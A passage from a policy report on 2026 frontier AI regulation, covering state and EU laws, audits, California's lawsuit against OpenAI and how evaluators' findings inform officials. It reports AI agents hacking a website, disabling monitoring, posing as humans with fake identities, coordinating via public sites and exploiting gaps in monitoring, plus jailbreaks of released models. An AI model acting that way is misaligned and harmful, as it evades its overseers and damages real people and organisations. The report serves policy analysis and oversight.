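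Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification. In the example of the 300-hour promise, California's attorney general needs a tip to learn about the missing hours, while an auditor in Illinois could routinely ask for the tester's records. But the developer hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, and a yearly audit may come months after the release. Both Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) say the audit duty starts in January 2028.

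Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because one safety policy could probably satisfy all three states, but a company would have to meet the shortest deadline for reporting incidents and arrange an audit for Illinois.

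The EU's AI Act differs more from SB 53 because its duties apply whatever a company's own policy contains, so a company that follows a weak policy can still be in breach. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter resembles the companies' own policies, with risk tiers, safeguards and a published framework, but adds commitments that many of those policies lack. Companies that sign agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Deadlines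 for reporting incidents depend on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. Companies that sign set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission will need to be willing to reject criteria that are too lax.

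### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that give the state some control over who can call themselves an AI auditor. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, but they prepare for a time when more companies need one.

The first, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation can charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It will also report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.

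These rules, like the evaluators' own conditions, let the company choose who assesses it. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible.

The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), by 1 January 2029 the agency must set up a public registry where people can also report an auditor's misconduct. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary review of catastrophic risk like METR's might not count.

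Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and they must turn down audits where a financial or personal interest could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier drafts would also have banned auditors for 12 months from joining a company they had audited and from auditing a recent employer, but the final digest contains neither ban. An auditor could therefore finish a report in June and start work for the company in July, provided they hadn't discussed the job before the audit ended.

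At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. A supporter replied that business depends on audited financial statements and that AI needs the same kind of public confidence. The Chamber has a point that standards should come before a registry, but the state has until 2028 to write criteria for designated organisations and until 2029 to open the registry, which leaves some time for standards to develop.

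Illinois and California have each set up only part of an auditing system. Illinois will require audits in 2028, a year before California has to open its registry of auditors, and California won't require frontier developers to hire the auditors it registers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws are only the first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

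### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

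The accord fits on one page and commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

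On paper, the third layer goes further than California's SB 53, since that law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, each company can decide how much to show an auditor, and OpenAI has already presented its narrow pilots as fulfilling the accord.

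ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The agreement's text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Several of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments didn't keep a voluntary promise to publish a document, and the public will find it harder to check the accord's internal controls than to check whether a document was published.

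A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells the public that it has working controls when it doesn't, a state may be able to sue it for deceiving consumers. California is now making this kind of argument against OpenAI.

### The case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety.

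SB 53 was in force when the attack happened, but the claims reported in the news rest on older, general laws. One claim is public nuisance, which Bonta bases on the risk to infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The other is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both can cover conduct outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident.

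Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, but the order to change practices would probably matter more to OpenAI either way.

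Much of the dispute will depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It cites its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

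OpenAI can fairly complain of selective enforcement, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported intrusions. Its reply is weaker as a defence of its safeguards, because other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. If the danger was already familiar before July, it would have been easier to foresee. OpenAI took most of the steps it lists after the attack. They may persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but they can't show that its earlier practices were safe.

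The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop, the complaint says OpenAI responded mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. No court has tested any of these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the court could compel OpenAI to hand over internal records, which no embedded evaluator can do.

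The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the industry more broadly. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry does not imply wrongdoing and may end without a case.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

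Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them at the federal level. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, notes that a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing these laws failed in Congress in July 2025. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

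An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't stop states from passing more. New York finalised the RAISE Act in March 2026, Illinois passed its audit requirement that summer, and California added its two laws on auditors in September. A successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could still override any of these laws. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

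California and New York can also let companies follow any federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's and aim to address catastrophic risk. A company that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates the state law. This would reduce duplicate paperwork while keeping the state's rules enforceable, but it covers only incident reports, not the rest of a safety policy.

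### Objections to turning company policies into law

The most serious problem for SB 53 is that companies may promise less once their promises bind them. A lawyer who thinks any specific number could lead to a penalty has good reason to replace "300 hours" with "appropriate testing". A company could also put cautious wording in the policy it publishes for the state and keep its ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document.

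SB 53 partly addresses this tactic. It prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a voluntary policy that it ignores. But it doesn't prevent a company from openly publishing a vague policy. Minimum requirements would work better. The EU imposes some directly, and New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require more detailed disclosure. Illinois's auditors can check whether a company follows its policy, but they won't find much if the policy is vague.

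Companies' safety disclosures can also be used against them. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. A legal duty to report is the best remedy, because companies then can't avoid scrutiny by staying silent, but SB 53 defines an incident too narrowly to have much of this effect.

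**Standards written early may become outdated.** If a law had required a particular biology test in 2026, companies could still be running it long after every model had passed. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by letting companies choose their tests and requiring them to review their policies every year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the main definitions each year. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is harder to update because that takes a new law, and developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power. Lawmakers acknowledged in the law's text that they might need to legislate again for smaller companies and for models behind the frontier.

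**Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.** The cheapest audit proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, and a hundredth of that share for a company with $50 billion. The three states limit the problem by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report critical incidents, publish basic facts about its models and avoid misleading statements, but it doesn't need a safety policy. These exemptions also mean that a small company with a very dangerous model faces fewer checks.

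**Certification could protect companies from lawsuits.** This was a reasonable fear about SB 813, because an early version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Companies would then have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and injured people could have lost their right to compensation because of that certifier's mistake.

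The legislature removed the immunity. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a company can show the court a favourable audit, but the injured person can argue that the auditor missed the problem. The audit may still impress a jury more than it should, especially if its scope was narrow.

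## How independent findings can inform policy decisions

A law can require a company to hand over evidence, but an official still has to decide what to do with it. An evaluator discovers something and reports it, an official interprets it, and someone chooses a response. A finding can lose its value at any of these steps.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was running routine cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when agents began taking actions nobody had asked for. The Indian Express reports that in the worst case, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website. In August, the institute published an account describing "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

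Officials interpreted this differently. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, stressed that the actions had failed and the institute had quickly stopped them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in a statement on recent incidents of this kind that detecting them after the fact would not be enough. In October, Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for containing incidents with AI agents and supporting the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He also referred to the intrusion into Australia's health statistics portal, so the institute's finding was probably only one of several reasons for this decision.

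### What makes a finding usable

An official can act on a finding more easily if someone has already stated what result would justify action. The US government had no such threshold on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

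Anthropic complied but disagreed about the danger. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company calling the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that developers and governments had no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the company then drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which includes a standard definition of a "universal" jailbreak. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a framework in May, they could have spent June using it to assess the jailbreak.

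The Commerce Department had the power to act but lacked an agreed measure. The British institute can measure models, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in October that it doesn't certify them and can't stop a company from releasing one the institute considers dangerous, Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee that they would respond to a credible warning from the institute or the intelligence services, though the companies would decide for themselves whether a warning was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* adds that they don't always control models that other companies host.

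Findings also have to arrive in time to inform a decision. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by mid-October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the United States, a June executive order invites companies to give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. That is long enough for the quickest audit described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but not for the more thorough ones.

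Findings that can be compared across companies help an official choose between a general rule and an order against one company. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to one developer. But officials shouldn't rank the companies by incident count, because a company that shares more records will appear to have more incidents.

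Finally, the official needs to know how uncertain the evaluator is. "Low risk" could mean 1% to the evaluator and 15% to the official, and those two risks may require different responses.

### Four uses of a finding

| Use | What the official wants to know | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a rule | Is the problem common and serious enough for a general requirement? | Proposed laws in Congress after the Hugging Face attack |
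| Triggering an existing rule | Has this model met a condition we already wrote down? | Companies adding safeguards under their own policies; no known case under a public rule |
| Allocating public effort | Where should testers and security engineers go first? | British work on government systems and agent incidents |
| Checking whether a rule works | Has the rule changed what companies do? | No known case for a public rule |

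In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam called the Hugging Face attack a potential catalyst for legislation. He believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California's law requires some reports, but only for a narrow class of incidents. Subramanyam co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, both of which were still proposals when he spoke.

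California offers an example of independent findings informing law. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 53, which became law later that year, includes versions of all three. The report drew on general research and the history of other industries rather than an evaluator's finding about a particular company, and it took no position on any bill.

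The best examples of a finding triggering an existing rule come from the companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several of them released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The Fable 5 order used an existing government power, but there was no agreed severity level from which Anthropic could have predicted when to expect it.

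The British government provides the clearest example of how independent findings can help allocate effort. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes test results from December 2025. Models completed around 50% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. By October 2026, two government pilots had used AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and the government's central monitoring service had cut the average wait for a repair from 50 days to eight. Better attackers are a good reason to repair systems faster, but no public evidence shows that the institute's results prompted this work.

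Nobody appears to have used independent findings to check whether a public rule on frontier AI works. The nearest case is a review in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA reports that the evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. But the review tested a company's own safeguard rather than a public rule, and the evaluators did not verify the repairs.

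California could use independent findings to check how often companies follow its reporting rule. Suppose evaluators independently discover 20 incidents that companies had to report, and the state has reports of 12 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate may also be too high, since a company is more likely to report an incident that an outsider already knows about. The state would have to do the comparison itself, because the public can't see the reports.

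### Hearings and inquiries in 2026

Calls for a congressional investigation of the Hugging Face attack began soon after OpenAI disclosed it. In July, Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that Congress should replace voluntary risk management with enforceable standards.

On 9 September, after METR and OpenAI had published their reports, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he accused the company of redacting many important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour. Senator Richard Blumenthal separately asked about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate.

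A Senate inquiry can cover what the outside investigators' agreement left out. The investigators examined only part of an episode that lasted around two months and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Senator Hawley asked for the company's policies and procedures as well as its records of the incident. He could request these without repeating the investigators' work on what the agents did.

In Britain, the House of Commons business committee wanted to know whether companies should have to submit models for independent testing before release and report serious incidents, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. At its hearing on 13 October, Anthropic's representative supported mandatory rules, and OpenAI's wanted some, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's pointed to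 Britain's existing sector regulators. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, confirmed that the current regime was entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's representative cited the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra to MPs as proof that the company takes safety seriously. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him saying the model "didn't refuse enough". The decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but the MPs would have needed to see the test results and the standard, preferably after an outsider had checked both, to judge how demanding the standard was and how far short the model fell.

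### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report takes no position on what governments should do about this.

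When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in a web article that any "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing technology.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure before they happen. The paper compares the situation to the space shuttle Challenger, which by the authors' count had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth. After nine successes, the calculation used earlier for 300 clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 28% on the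 failure rate.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a certain use. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had fully adopted a requirement for independent risk assessments.

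They also point out that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Readers should know about the ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. The report calls its approach "trust but verify" and recommends thresholds that officials can revise or replace. Casper and colleagues' list includes all of the report's main tools: whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. The remaining dispute is mostly over how much evidence a government should have before it restricts a model.

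Opponents of process rules say they are burdensome and will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if stricter rules follow, it will be because lawmakers found the new evidence persuasive. The first answer is weaker, because a company can finish a voluntary assessment on its own schedule, while a compulsory one that takes three months can delay a product as much as a temporary ban. Still, most process rules impose a small burden and are easy to reverse compared with a catastrophe, so the case for adopting them early is strong.

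People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can agree now on what result would justify acting, so they can write the rule without first settling their disagreement.

### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that could enable a novice to break into a hospital's network. Evaluator A gives a new model one attempt at each of 100 test tasks, and the model completes 38. Evaluator B gives it better tools and ten attempts at each task, and the model completes 61. Evaluator A estimates a 5% chance that the model has crossed the law's threshold, while Evaluator B estimates 60%.

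Chance doesn't explain the gap between methods A and B, whose 95% ranges are roughly 28 to 48 tasks and 51 to 71 tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only confirm that the two methods give different results. B's ten attempts are realistic because an attacker can keep trying, but a novice might not be able to assemble B's tools.

The official can allow the release, require the safeguards now, or hold the model for two weeks for a joint test. Assume that releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards causes $400 million of expected harm, that the safeguards prevent this harm but cost $60 million in delays and lost usefulness, and that the joint test costs $10 million and gives the right answer. These figures are invented. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

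| Choice | Formula | If A is right about *p* | If B is right about *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 400*p* | 20 | 240 |
| Safeguards now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Test first, then decide | 10 + 60*p* | 13 | 46 |

Testing first is cheapest for any *p* between about 3% and 83%. Both evaluators' estimates fall in that range, so the official doesn't need to decide which one is right.

This changes if the joint test misses one dangerous model in five. Testing first then costs 10 + 128*p* million dollars, which is about $16 million on A's estimate and $87 million on B's. An official who believes A should still test, but one who believes B should require the safeguards immediately. If the harm were $40 million instead of $400 million, releasing the model would be cheapest on both estimates, even with a perfect test.

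So the most useful further evidence is whatever could move the official across one of these boundaries:

- A repeats the test with ten attempts and ordinary tools. If the model still completes around 60 tasks, B's estimate becomes more credible.
- Novices try to break into a copy of a hospital network with the model's help. If they fail even with B's tools, *p* may fall below 3%, and the official can allow the release.
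- Experts attack the safeguards the model already has. If these hold, the harm from releasing it is smaller than the official assumed.
- The company shows that it can withdraw the model quickly, which also reduces the harm. It can't do this once it has published the weights.

The calculation adds up losses to different people. A delay hurts the company and its customers, while an attack hurts hospitals and patients. A company that makes this decision alone has reason to give too little weight to the hospitals and patients.

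In the Fable 5 dispute, the government restricted access first. All users lost access for more than two weeks, although the order covered only foreign nationals. The new filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. It is hard to say whether the order was worth these disruptions, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened if the model had stayed available.

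### What to publish and what to tell only officials

Casper and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones. A working exploit, the name of an organisation with an unfixed weakness, or the details of how a model helps with a pathogen should go only to officials who need them. The evaluator can still publish its conclusion, the threshold, the dates, the models it tested and a description of what it left out. Many security details can also become public once the problem is fixed.

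Telling only officials has a drawback, because outsiders often find what officials and companies miss. Outside researchers discovered the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and Reuters reported that the agents had used more than ten other sites. Officials may also stay quiet for their own reasons, such as avoiding a dispute with a company or an allied government.

If a regulator had received METR and Redwood's full report on OpenAI's monitoring as well as the public summary, it could at least have told readers whether the summary was fair, and it could also have checked the repairs.

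Even an accurate public report can mislead if its scope is narrow or readers remember only its best result. In the British institute's December 2025 report, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A minister who heard only the first result might move money away from testing safeguards, even though an attacker could still bypass them in a matter of hours.

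An evaluator can make such mistakes less likely by stating the scope in the same sentence as the conclusion. Suppose a company uses five models internally, and an evaluator examines two of them and finds no sabotage. If the evaluator writes "We found no sabotage in two of the company's five internal models" instead of "We found no sabotage", an official will know to ask about the other three.
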